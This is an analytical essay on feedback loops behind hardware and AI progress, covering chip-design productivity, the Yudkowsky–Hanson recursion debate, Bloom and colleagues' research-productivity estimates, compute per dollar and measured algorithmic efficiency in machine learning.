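The example for 2001 is a three-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser. At 91,000 gates per designer per year, the design takes 33 designer-years and costs $15.1 million. At the 1990 rate of 4,000, it would take 750 designer-years and cost $342.4 million.

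Later editions of the model include the same comparison for newer chips. *DA Perspectives and Futures* (Kahng, 2017) gives the result for 2011, and *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li) gives the result for 2013.

| Year of chip | Cost with all improvements | Improvements removed | Cost without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15.1 million | 1993–2001 | $342.4 million | 23 |
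| 2011 | $40 million | 1993–2009 | $7.7 billion | 193 |
| 2013 | $45.4 million | After 2000 | $1 billion | 22 |

The ratios do not measure how much the hardware trend sped up because of better tools. In the 2001 example, the ratio of 23 is the rise in gates per designer, from 4,000 to 91,000, expressed in dollars. The model also assumes that a company would design the same chip at the old productivity, but no company would have spent $7.7 billion designing one consumer chip. A company would have made a simpler chip instead. The roadmap allows for this in its conclusion that, without further improvements, either costs become prohibitive or chips have less valuable content.

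The model does show that better tools limited the growth in design costs. Chips became far more complex between 2001 and 2013, but the cost of designing a typical one only tripled. More recently, tools have been less able to contain costs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* cites estimates that development cost almost triples from the 7 nm generation of chips to the next, 5 nm.

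These figures also give a rough estimate of γ, the strength of the loop. If productivity grew 33% a year while complexity grew 60%, γ was about 0.6. If only the software steps count, γ was about 0.16. Even 0.16 may overstate the effect of better chips, because programmers also improved design software by inventing better algorithms. Both estimates are for chip designers, who are only some of the people behind the hardware trend.

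### Intel with ten-year-old computers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in "Sustained Strong Recursion" (2008) that the loop in chip design was weak. The essay was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI system could improve itself very rapidly.

Yudkowsky proposed testing how strong a loop is by changing the quality of researchers' technology and seeing how much their pace changes. He guessed that chips would take perhaps 19 months to double if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and 17 if they received sealed computers from 2018, compared with the usual 18. Intel presumably spent much less on computers than on salaries and factories, so a lack of computing power was unlikely to be holding it back. Yudkowsky invited anyone at Intel to correct him.

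Some commenters replied that nobody could simulate a current chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would use clusters of old computers and spend more on them.

IBM's experience supports this answer for logic testing. The tests are independent of each other, so IBM had been running them on large groups of workstations since 1990. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a ten-year-old one is about a hundred times slower, and a company would need a hundred times as many to do the same work. Whether it could afford them depends on how much of its design budget already goes to computers. The budget would roughly double if that share is 1% and rise about elevenfold if it is 10%.

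A commenter who had worked at Intel, including two years in manufacturing process engineering, explained that the company depended on physical simulations, and that software to run them well on many processors was hard to write and even harder to change. The commenter thought that design cycle time would scale closely with computing power. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how much Intel depended on physical simulation.

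But when Yudkowsky asked for an estimate of the effect on Moore's law, the former Intel employee gave a more qualified answer. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and much of the work on a new process is physical experiments. If better computers didn't speed up that work, computers from ten years in the future would let designers finish hundreds of times faster, but they would have no more transistors to use. They would probably try more radical designs. With computers from ten years earlier, Intel would have released new designs more slowly and taken fewer risks. The whole curve would become much steeper only if process development also sped up in proportion to computing power, which the former employee called a very big "if".

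Another participant noted that the speed of individual processors had stopped rising exponentially in the years before the debate, yet transistor counts kept growing. Intel's progress should have slowed if it had depended on faster individual processors. If developers had instead learned to run the simulations in parallel, Intel could have bought more computers earlier and moved ahead of the trend.

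A later reply was that Intel had no reason to move faster than Moore's law. Chip companies treated the law as a shared schedule and bought enough computing power to meet it at the lowest cost. On this account, better computers would mostly have saved Intel money, and the trend would have stayed the same until companies decided a faster schedule was worth paying for.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

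For contrast, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical loop that would be strong. In it, the researchers are software running on the chips they design, and so is the rest of the economy, which buys the chips and builds the factories. Robots speed up at the same rate as the chips, so when chips become twice as fast, everyone thinks and works twice as fast.

Assume that researchers still need 18 months of their own time to double chip speed. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The researchers then run at double speed, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that 4.5. The total is

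18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into three years, or into about 26 months if speed rises continuously instead of in steps. Physical limits would end the process long before then, and Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic. It was meant to show what a strong loop looks like under the same test. If these researchers received chips six doublings better, they would work 64 times as fast.

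Hanson objected to the word "recursion". Two things can help each other grow without growth accelerating, so finding a loop does little to show that growth will accelerate. That depends on the other terms in the equation, as the idea production function shows. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's model left out items that even the simplest growth models include. He also asked where the line was between the "tremendous" effect that would make a loop strong and a "fractional" one, and Yudkowsky's test has no cut-off.

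Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that human brains did not get faster during the decades of Moore's law, so the curve shows what researchers of constant speed can do, and faster researchers should produce a steeper curve.

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic in these discussions, replied that brains were only part of what produced the curve. Engineers also had better machines, better software and more accumulated knowledge every year. The extrapolation therefore already included the loop, and Tyler agreed with a reader who concluded that there was no reason to expect progress faster than the trend. Tyler had also argued in 2008 that the loop extended beyond Intel. Intel's chips helped the people who wrote its design software and built its other equipment, so a test that changed only Intel's own computers would miss much of the effect.

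Tyler was right about what the curve includes, but the conclusion follows only if the feedback from earlier chips to chip design stays equally strong. A faster computer does not make a human designer think faster, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the designer's thinking speeds up with the hardware.

Still, Tyler's point shows that the sum to 36 months includes some double counting. Historically, computers got faster while brains did not, so each new generation of researchers could run more simulations per hour of thought. Researchers who sped up along with their chips would lose this advantage, because each doubling would halve the time a simulation takes but also double the speed at which they think. If the old tools contributed to the trend, each further doubling would take more than 18 months of the researchers' own time.

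The estimates of γ show how much this could matter. Suppose for simplicity that research output is proportional to research input (λ = 1), and that all past gains in designers' productivity came from faster computers. Doubling chip speed then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1 − γ) instead of 2. The sum rises from 36 months to about 41 if γ is 0.16, and to about 74 if γ is 0.6. The curve still bends sharply in both cases, so Yudkowsky's conclusion holds, but the outcome he predicts arrives later.

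### Whether tools were necessary and whether they set the pace

The people who thought that old computers would make the work impossible and those who thought they would hardly slow the trend were partly answering different questions: whether engineers could have designed modern chips without recent tools, and whether better tools made the hardware trend steeper.

A comparison by Kahng and colleagues helps separate them. They ran the same small test circuits through four releases of a leading placement and routing program, dating from 2010 to 2015. On an older manufacturing process (45 nm), the 2010 release produced circuits that used 9% more power and 13% more wire than those from the 2015 release. On a newer process (28 nm), the two oldest releases could not finish one of the circuits properly and left more than 5,000 violations of the manufacturing rules.

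Five years of software improvement therefore made a modest difference on the old process and a decisive one on the new process. The experiment compares versions of software, not generations of computers, but the same distinction applies. Engineers may need new tools to use a new process, even if those tools did nothing to make the process arrive sooner.

Manufacturing has mattered more to the pace of the hardware trend. The 2001 roadmap notes that investment in manufacturing technology had "by far dominated" investment in design technology. Kahng and colleagues put the design-software industry's revenue at a stable 2% or so of chip revenue. Such low spending suggests that companies saw their main constraint elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the software contributed little. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999) lists more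 productive design tools as one of seven ways to lower the cost of each transistor or bit, alongside larger wafers, cheaper packaging and better use of factory equipment.

Computers also help to develop the manufacturing process, which is a second way that earlier chips help produce later ones. The 1999 roadmap calls for better simulation software to develop new kinds of transistors in time. This help could matter more than help with chip design, because process development limits transistor counts. But it can't be measured from productivity figures, such as gates per designer, or from estimates of design cost.

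Faster design can also shift the hardware trend earlier without making it steeper. A US military research programme that Kahng and colleagues describe aimed to cut the design time of certain complex chips from 130 weeks to 30. By the industry's rule of thumb, Moore's law amounts to an improvement of about 1% a week, so releasing a chip 100 weeks earlier puts it ahead of the old trend by a factor of about 2.7. But a company can gain those 100 weeks only once. The next chip also arrives 100 weeks early, so the trend continues at its old slope unless earlier chips speed up the development of later ones.

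There is better evidence that design limited progress after 2007. Each new manufacturing generation still allowed transistor density to double, but density in leading products rose by a factor of only about 1.6. Kahng and colleagues call the difference a design capability gap. On a logarithmic scale, products improved at about two-thirds of the rate that manufacturing allowed. If design was the whole cause, perfect design tools could have made density grow about one and a half times as fast. That effect would be much larger than Yudkowsky's month in either direction, but it is an upper limit, since designers could not use more density than the factories offered.

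Growth in functions per chip did not accelerate as design tools improved. During the 1990s, a designer's output rose by about a third each year, yet the 1999 roadmap projected that the number of functions per chip would double every two years, compared with every 18 months in the past. This fits the steady view, but it does not mean the loop was negligible, because the slowdown might have been worse without better tools.

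Higher spending also helped offset the growing difficulty of the work. Intel built its first factory in 1970 for less than $5 million, and Spencer and Seitz expected a new factory to cost about $2 billion by 2000. The number of researchers rose steeply as well, so better tools explain only part of the steady growth.

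## The research effort behind Moore's law

Semiconductor companies kept transistor counts on a steady trend by doing far more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a processor kept doubling about every two years. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014, doubling about every six weeks.

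### From spending to researchers

Bloom and colleagues started with money instead of a count of people. The financial database Compustat gave them the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also research other products, so patent records served to estimate how much of their budgets went to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues then divided each year's total by a typical salary for skilled workers, the average income of American men with a college degree:

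effective researchers = research spending ÷ average income of college graduates

A company that spends $10 million when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs only 50 and spends the other half of the money on equipment. Dividing spending by pay keeps general wage growth from looking like extra effort. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as companies pay them less.

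This method counts tools only by their cost. When a company buys more workstations or design software, measured effort goes up. But if a new workstation costs as much as the old one, relative to salaries, and runs ten times as fast, measured effort stays the same. Anything the extra speed contributes appears as higher research productivity.

### An 18-fold fall in research productivity

Bloom and colleagues treat progress as constant over the whole period. A doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. Research productivity is that 35% divided by the number of effective researchers, so it fell by the same factor as effort rose. Over 43 years, the rate of decline is

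ln 18 / 43 = 6.7% a year

The published figure is a 6.8% annual decline in research productivity, because research effort rose slightly more than 18-fold. At this rate productivity halves every ten years, so companies have to double their research effort every ten years to stay on the trend.

The same figures give β, the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. This means each doubling of the transistor count made the same research effort about 13% less productive.

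That is a gentle decline compared with other fields. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because transistor counts grew so quickly, and demand for better chips was probably strong enough to justify the rising cost.

The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as effort towards Moore's law.

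| Spending counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18x | 6.8% |
| Each company's budget weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8x | 4.8% |
| Broad count, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer specialised firms | 26x | 7.6% |
| Intel only | 347x | 13.6% |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a very large firm. In 1971 Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's estimated research spending. The 8-fold figure may be too low, because only 8% of Intel's patents were in the semiconductor class by 2010, and patents on processor design often fall into other classes.

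In their *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom and colleagues also tried other wage measures, in case the average graduate had become less skilled as more people went to college. With these measures, research productivity fell by 5.6% to 5.8% a year. Allowing for duplicated work, with λ at 0.75, lowers the annual decline to 5.1%.

### How much better tools offset

The fitted β of 0.2 already includes the effect of the feedback loop, so if Bloom and colleagues measured effort correctly, the underlying difficulty rose more than 18-fold. They similarly point out that help from other fields, such as an advance in materials science that leads to better chips, makes research productivity look higher, so it cannot explain a measured decline.

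How much more the difficulty rose depends on how heavily the research relied on computers. Suppose computing took a constant share of research budgets, and the amount of computing a year's salary could buy grew 30% a year. Suppose also that with a 10% share, 10% more computing raises the total research input by 1%. The table shows the result for several illustrative shares. The last column assumes that companies would have raised their spending at the same pace even if their computers had never improved.

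| Share of research budget spent on computing | Rise in underlying difficulty, 1971–2014 | Doubling time of transistor counts without better research computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18x | 2.0 years |
| 1% | 20x | 2.1 years |
| 5% | 34x | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 65x | 2.9 years |

With a 10% share, better computers would have cut the doubling time by almost a third while leaving the trend perfectly straight.

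The calculation assumes that cheap computing can keep replacing people and other equipment at the same rate. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, found that substitution is harder than this. Using data on the whole US economy from 1968 to 2019, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between research equipment and researchers of 0.7 to 0.8. With an elasticity below 1, each further gain in computing adds less once computing is plentiful.

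Growiec and colleagues also found no long-run fall in research productivity once they counted equipment. They argue that ideas are no harder to find than before, but that finding them takes better equipment, which is in short supply. Their result depends partly on how they measure output. New patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1% a year. Dividing each year's applications by the number of patents already in force gives something closer to a percentage growth rate. By that measure, output per researcher fell by 1.3% a year, so exponential growth in patents became harder to sustain.

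The theory that Bloom and colleagues tested already accounted for better tools. As Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, many growth models predict that a constant number of researchers can keep growth steady, because their computers and other equipment improve along with the economy. For this to hold in chips, tools had to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. The 18-fold rise in effort is evidence that they did not. It is less clear why difficulty would outpace tools. The blog Nintil, which rechecked the study in 2020, points out that physicists today build particle colliders with computers and materials that the Curies never had, but says it has no good explanation for the gap.

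A loop that was too weak to accelerate progress in the past could still become strong enough to do so. Transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort (35/6.8). If everything that goes into chip research improved in proportion to the chips, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, progress would accelerate as long as this ratio stayed above 1 after correcting for the old loop. With the highest estimate of γ from chip design, 0.6, the corrected ratio is about 1.3. The historical decline in research productivity would therefore not be enough to prevent acceleration, though slow factories and physical experiments still could.

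### If research effort stops growing

As long as β is above zero after counting the help from tools, a straight line requires growing effort. If the industry held its effort constant, the growth rate of transistor counts after t years would be

g = 35% / (1 + 0.068t)

| Years after effort stops growing | Growth rate | Doubling time | Transistor count relative to start | Count on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
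| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years | 1x | 1x |
| 10 | 21% | 3.3 years | 14x | 33x |
| 20 | 15% | 4.7 years | 83x | 1,100x |

A milder slowdown follows if effort keeps growing but at half its old rate. The doubling time then lengthens gradually to four years.

These forecasts don't require an estimate of how much tools contributed, because the fitted β already includes their help.

So a forecaster who extends the hardware trend also assumes that the industry will keep doubling its research effort every ten years. In the past, that growth came from human researchers and larger budgets. If it comes from AI labour in the future, AI could do a great deal of chip research without raising progress above the trend.

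### Objections to the measure of progress

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result follows from measuring progress in percentages. An idea that shrinks every transistor by 10% raises the count by a fixed percentage, but another idea might add a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, while research effort grew 18-fold. Measured by the number of transistors added, research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold.

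Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their evidence is about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They had already written in the study that a title about exponential growth would be more accurate in some ways.

The choice of unit doesn't affect forecasts, because both descriptions fit the same idea production function. With β at 0.2, percentage growth per researcher falls in proportion to A^(−0.2), while the number of transistors added per researcher rises in proportion to A^0.8. A millionfold increase in A therefore raises the number of transistors added per researcher by a factor of about 63,000, close to the figure that Guzey and colleagues calculate. A constant research effort adds more transistors every year but still falls behind the exponential trend.

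Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold rise in effort. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had themselves found. If half of that research went into other devices, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise falls to 4-fold. It disappears if the most talented people left for software companies and the average chip researcher came to have a quarter as many ideas. Guzey and colleagues argue that several plausible corrections could together overturn a result that looks secure, though they don't believe effort was in fact constant.

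Bloom and colleagues responded by asking whether anyone believes that the number and quality of researchers working on Moore's law were the same in 1975 and 2005. They had also argued that dividing spending by wages corrects for talent, since companies pay less talented researchers less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay differs less than ability does. That is plausible, but a fourfold drop in average ability is a lot to assume without direct evidence.

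Clancy considers the objection that companies shifted some of their research to goals other than transistor density. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of semiconductor research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Nintil tested this objection by looking only at equipment makers and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. These companies spend little on design goals like power efficiency. Their research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, although part of the increase reflects TSMC's growth from a small company into a leading one.

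Research in general looks more productive when its output is measured in patents. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a 45-year study of US firms, which found that patents per unit of research input had increased. But that result is weak evidence about Moore's law, since a company can file more patents without fitting more transistors on a chip.

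### From transistor counts to computation per dollar

Transistor counts also don't measure how much each transistor adds to performance. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter, so each generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed. Then engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep heat under control, and clock speeds levelled off. Companies instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helped only programs that could divide their work among them.

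If Bloom and colleagues had measured the speed of a single processor, they would have found a larger fall in research productivity. Cost is another possible measure. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by an average of 20% to 30% a year while the old pattern lasted.

The end of rising clock speeds affected AI training less, because developers can divide the work among thousands of processors. Training is also mostly matrix multiplication, so engineers could build chips specialised for it. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance on 16-bit numbers rose 36% a year, thanks to more transistors and designs specialised for AI. Shorter number formats and dedicated matrix circuits, called tensor cores, brought further gains.

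The latest estimate of computation per dollar comes from Epoch AI and covers AI chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. After inflation, the performance an average dollar bought grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* still gave this figure in November 2026.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a chip does not score higher just for using shorter numbers. The speeds come from specification sheets, and actual speeds can be much lower. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at prices that include its high profit margins, but counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. A change in margins or in the mix of buyers could therefore shift the trend without any technical progress.

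Growth of 49% a year is somewhat faster than the 41% implied by a two-year doubling, but 41% is within the confidence interval. A longer comparison gives no sign of a recent change in the growth rate either. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. That is also growth of about 49% a year.

Over the three years, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The whole series covers little more than one change of generation, so the acceleration in the last 18 months may not reflect a lasting trend.

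The effort series ends in 2014, so it can't show how much research these gains required. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips, another input, rose about 16-fold after inflation between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while the performance each dollar bought rose about 2.5-fold. Most of the growth in new computing power therefore came from buyers spending more.

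## Algorithmic progress in machine learning since 2012

Effective compute also depends on the efficiency of algorithms, which is harder to measure than the speed or price of a chip. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation developers need to reach it.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current interest in neural networks. In their tests, AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to match that score.

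By 2019, training a network to match AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. This estimate is based on only six networks. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

| Network | Year | Saving relative to AlexNet | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1x | |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3x | 4.3x |
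| MobileNet | 2017 | 11x | 2.6x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21x | 1.9x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25x | 1.2x |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44x | 1.8x |

The savings also depend on how the test is run. AlexNet's full training took 90 passes through the data, but it had nearly the same accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30x. The learning rate sets how much a network changes at each training step, and lowering it on a smoother schedule often raised a later network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

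### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mainly on published results instead of retraining old models. They gathered 231 models with scores on standard collections of text and fitted a formula for the prediction error. In simplified form, it is

error = a / (N × e^(mt))^p + b / (D × e^(nt))^q

N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), D is the amount of training text, and t is the year. Better algorithms make each parameter more effective at rate m and each word of text more effective at rate n. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the overall rate of algorithmic progress is m + n.

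Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7x reduction per year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. Extending their estimates from 2014 to 2023 gives a total reduction of about 22,000x, but they warn that they did not observe a reduction that large anywhere in their data.

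Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress in such a fit is a residual, the improvement that growth in training computation does not explain, and that economists usually estimate productivity the same way. The residual therefore includes the effects of better training data, help from AI and errors in the formula.

### Savings that grow with the training budget

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000x. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut the computation needed by less than 2x. Even the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, made only a modest difference in small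 models. Together, all the tested changes cut the computation needed by 7.9x.

The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used for training. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of training computation gives a 352-fold reduction in the computation needed from switching from LSTMs to early transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text, gives another 3.7-fold reduction, and the remaining changes give 2.6-fold.

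The total is about 3,360x, and the two changes that depend on budget account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Better training data and untested innovations might explain the factor of 6.5 between this total and the 22,000x.

If the advantage of some algorithms grows with scale, measured algorithmic progress can rise for years without new discoveries. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and its measured advantage then grew because developers trained larger models. Faster research, with or without AI, would therefore have contributed less to the trend than its slope suggests. For the trend to continue, training compute would also have to keep growing, and for notable models it grew about fourfold a year.

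The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In a series of today's transformers that share an efficient design, called a mixture of experts, but have increasingly large training budgets, efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Their saving over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so that comparison shows no progress.

The extrapolation is very long, though. The largest LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of a typical 2023 compute budget, so small errors in the measured slopes would change the total considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test changes in training data.

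### Much higher estimates of catch-up progress

For a while, different methods seemed to agree that algorithmic progress was about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time at 8, 6 and 7½ months, but it questions what they measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies a rate of 3.5x a year, based on METR's time horizons.

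*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, reports a much higher figure. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls by 16x to 60x a year, depending on how one averages across capability levels. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3x to 60x.

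The higher figures are higher partly because they include some gains from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its first stage of training on text. Ho and colleagues covered only the first stage. Reasoning training alone may have cut the training computation needed to reach a given score on some benchmarks by a factor of ten, although reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, which is not counted as training computation.

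Distillation also reduces the computation needed to catch up. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the estimate then includes only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation.

Some of the extreme figures come from comparing very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that extrapolating from this pair would imply a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times. More likely, one company used its computation less efficiently than the other. Developers may also have tuned later models to do well on the benchmarks.

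| Source | What it covers | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements to language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | First-stage training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks that models complete | 3.5x (1.9x–37x) |
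| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score, main method | 6x (2x–50x) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x |

The rows of the table measure different things, so the difference between 1.7x and 60x does not show that progress sped up. Progress may still have become faster, and Epoch AI considers it possible that this has happened since the rise of post-training.

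Distillation is a feedback loop, because developers use existing AI to produce training data for new AI. It probably contributes a lot to catch-up progress, but it mainly helps developers reproduce capabilities that a larger model already has. A fast catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up progress at the leading companies.

### More researchers and more experiments

Research inputs grew quickly throughout the period. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought this growth was probably important for maintaining the pace of algorithmic progress.

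In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimate how fast research inputs grew at OpenAI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Staff numbers grew about 2.3x a year and spending on computation about 3.7x. They guess that computation accounts for about two-thirds of research costs. Weighting the two inputs by cost gives growth of about 3.2x a year in total research input, compared with about 3x for algorithmic efficiency.

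The ratio of these two growth rates, measured in logarithms, gives a return to research of about 0.96. Growth in these inputs alone could explain the steady progress, but a lower return combined with some help from AI would explain it equally well. The figures leave out academic researchers, whose numbers and chips probably grew more slowly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a return of 1.07, counting only staff as research input and using a pooled estimate of efficiency growth of about 2.5x a year. The difference between 0.96 and 1.07 is well within the margin of error, but the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration lies between them. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

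It is also unclear whether a shortage of researchers or of computation limited progress more. According to a review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether extra research labour can make up for scarce computation.

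The two models produced opposite results. In one, labour and computation substitute for each other fairly easily. In the other, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and extra labour helps very little without more chips. If the second model is right, faster coding with AI would have added little to algorithmic progress in those years.

### Automatic differentiation and shared frameworks

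Software helped AI researchers long before coding assistants existed. To train a neural network, a computer has to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand whenever they designed a new kind of network. Automatic differentiation software derives them from the program that describes the network, so a researcher can try a new design without redoing the mathematics.

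In the mid-2010s, Google released TensorFlow and Facebook released PyTorch. These free frameworks combine automatic differentiation with ready-made network components and code for running them on graphics chips. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), AlexNet took several months to build in 2012 but could later be written in a dozen lines of code. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks using PyTorch's example code.

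Despite this large gain in programming speed, image-recognition efficiency did not improve faster. It rose 4.3x in about two years up to GoogLeNet, doubling roughly once a year, and then about tenfold over the next five years, doubling every 18 months. Six networks are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show no sign of a speedup from better software. Perhaps programming was not the main constraint, or the frameworks offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

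The frameworks are a weak example of a feedback loop in AI, because people wrote them and better image classifiers did not improve them. Their effect is still part of the past trend, and it continues when AI agents do the research, because the agents can use the frameworks too.

### Automated architecture search

Automated architecture search is closer to a true feedback loop, because AI does a small part of AI research. A program, often a neural network, proposes designs for new networks, trains and tests them, and uses the scores to propose better ones.

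EfficientNet, the last network on the image-recognition curve, came from such a search. It was 1.8 times as efficient as the best earlier network, which is about 15% of the 44-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. That share probably overstates the search's contribution, because EfficientNet's designers also introduced a better method for choosing a network's size.

In 2017, Google researchers used another automated search to find Swish, an activation function (the simple formula a network applies to its internal signals). Many language models now use a variant called SwiGLU. But other researchers had already proposed the same function, and Gundlach and colleagues measured only small savings from better activation functions. People, not search programs, came up with the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

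The feedback loop was also weak because a better image classifier did little to improve the program that searched for the next classifier. More efficient training did let researchers test more designs with the same chips, but the loop would have become much stronger only if AI had gotten better at choosing which designs to test.

### What researchers estimated in late 2024

GitHub released Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, in 2021. Ho and colleagues' language-model data end in 2023, so coding assistants could have affected at most the last three years of their curve.

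In late 2024, the AI Futures Project surveyed four researchers at leading AI companies. They estimated that algorithmic progress at their companies was about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI released after 2022. Any help from earlier systems was therefore already in the baseline. These are estimates of the research speed-up, not of researcher uplift.

The survey was small and informal. Including responses from outside the original four, answers collected up to March 2025 ranged from just over 1.05x to 2x. The forecasters who ran the survey thought overestimates were more likely than underestimates, because at least two respondents seemed to confuse faster work with faster progress. Their own figure for December 2024, against a slightly later baseline, was 1.05x. (Estimates for later years are higher.)

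These answers put a rough limit on how much AI assistance contributed to the curve before 2025. Suppose progress without AI would have been steady over the 13 years from the start of 2012 to the end of 2024. If the speed-up rose evenly from nothing at the start of 2021 to 1.2x at the end of 2024, it averaged 1.1x over those four years. AI then added 0.4 years' worth of progress, out of a total of 13.4.

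| Assumed speed-up from AI | Share of 2012–2024 progress due to AI |
|---|---|
| Rises from nothing in 2021 to 1.1x at the end of 2024 | 1.5% |
| Rises from nothing in 2021 to 1.2x at the end of 2024 | 3% |
| Constant 1.2x from the start of 2021 | 6% |
| Rises from nothing in 2021 to 2x at the end of 2024 | 13% |
| Constant 1.2x from the start of 2012 | 17% |

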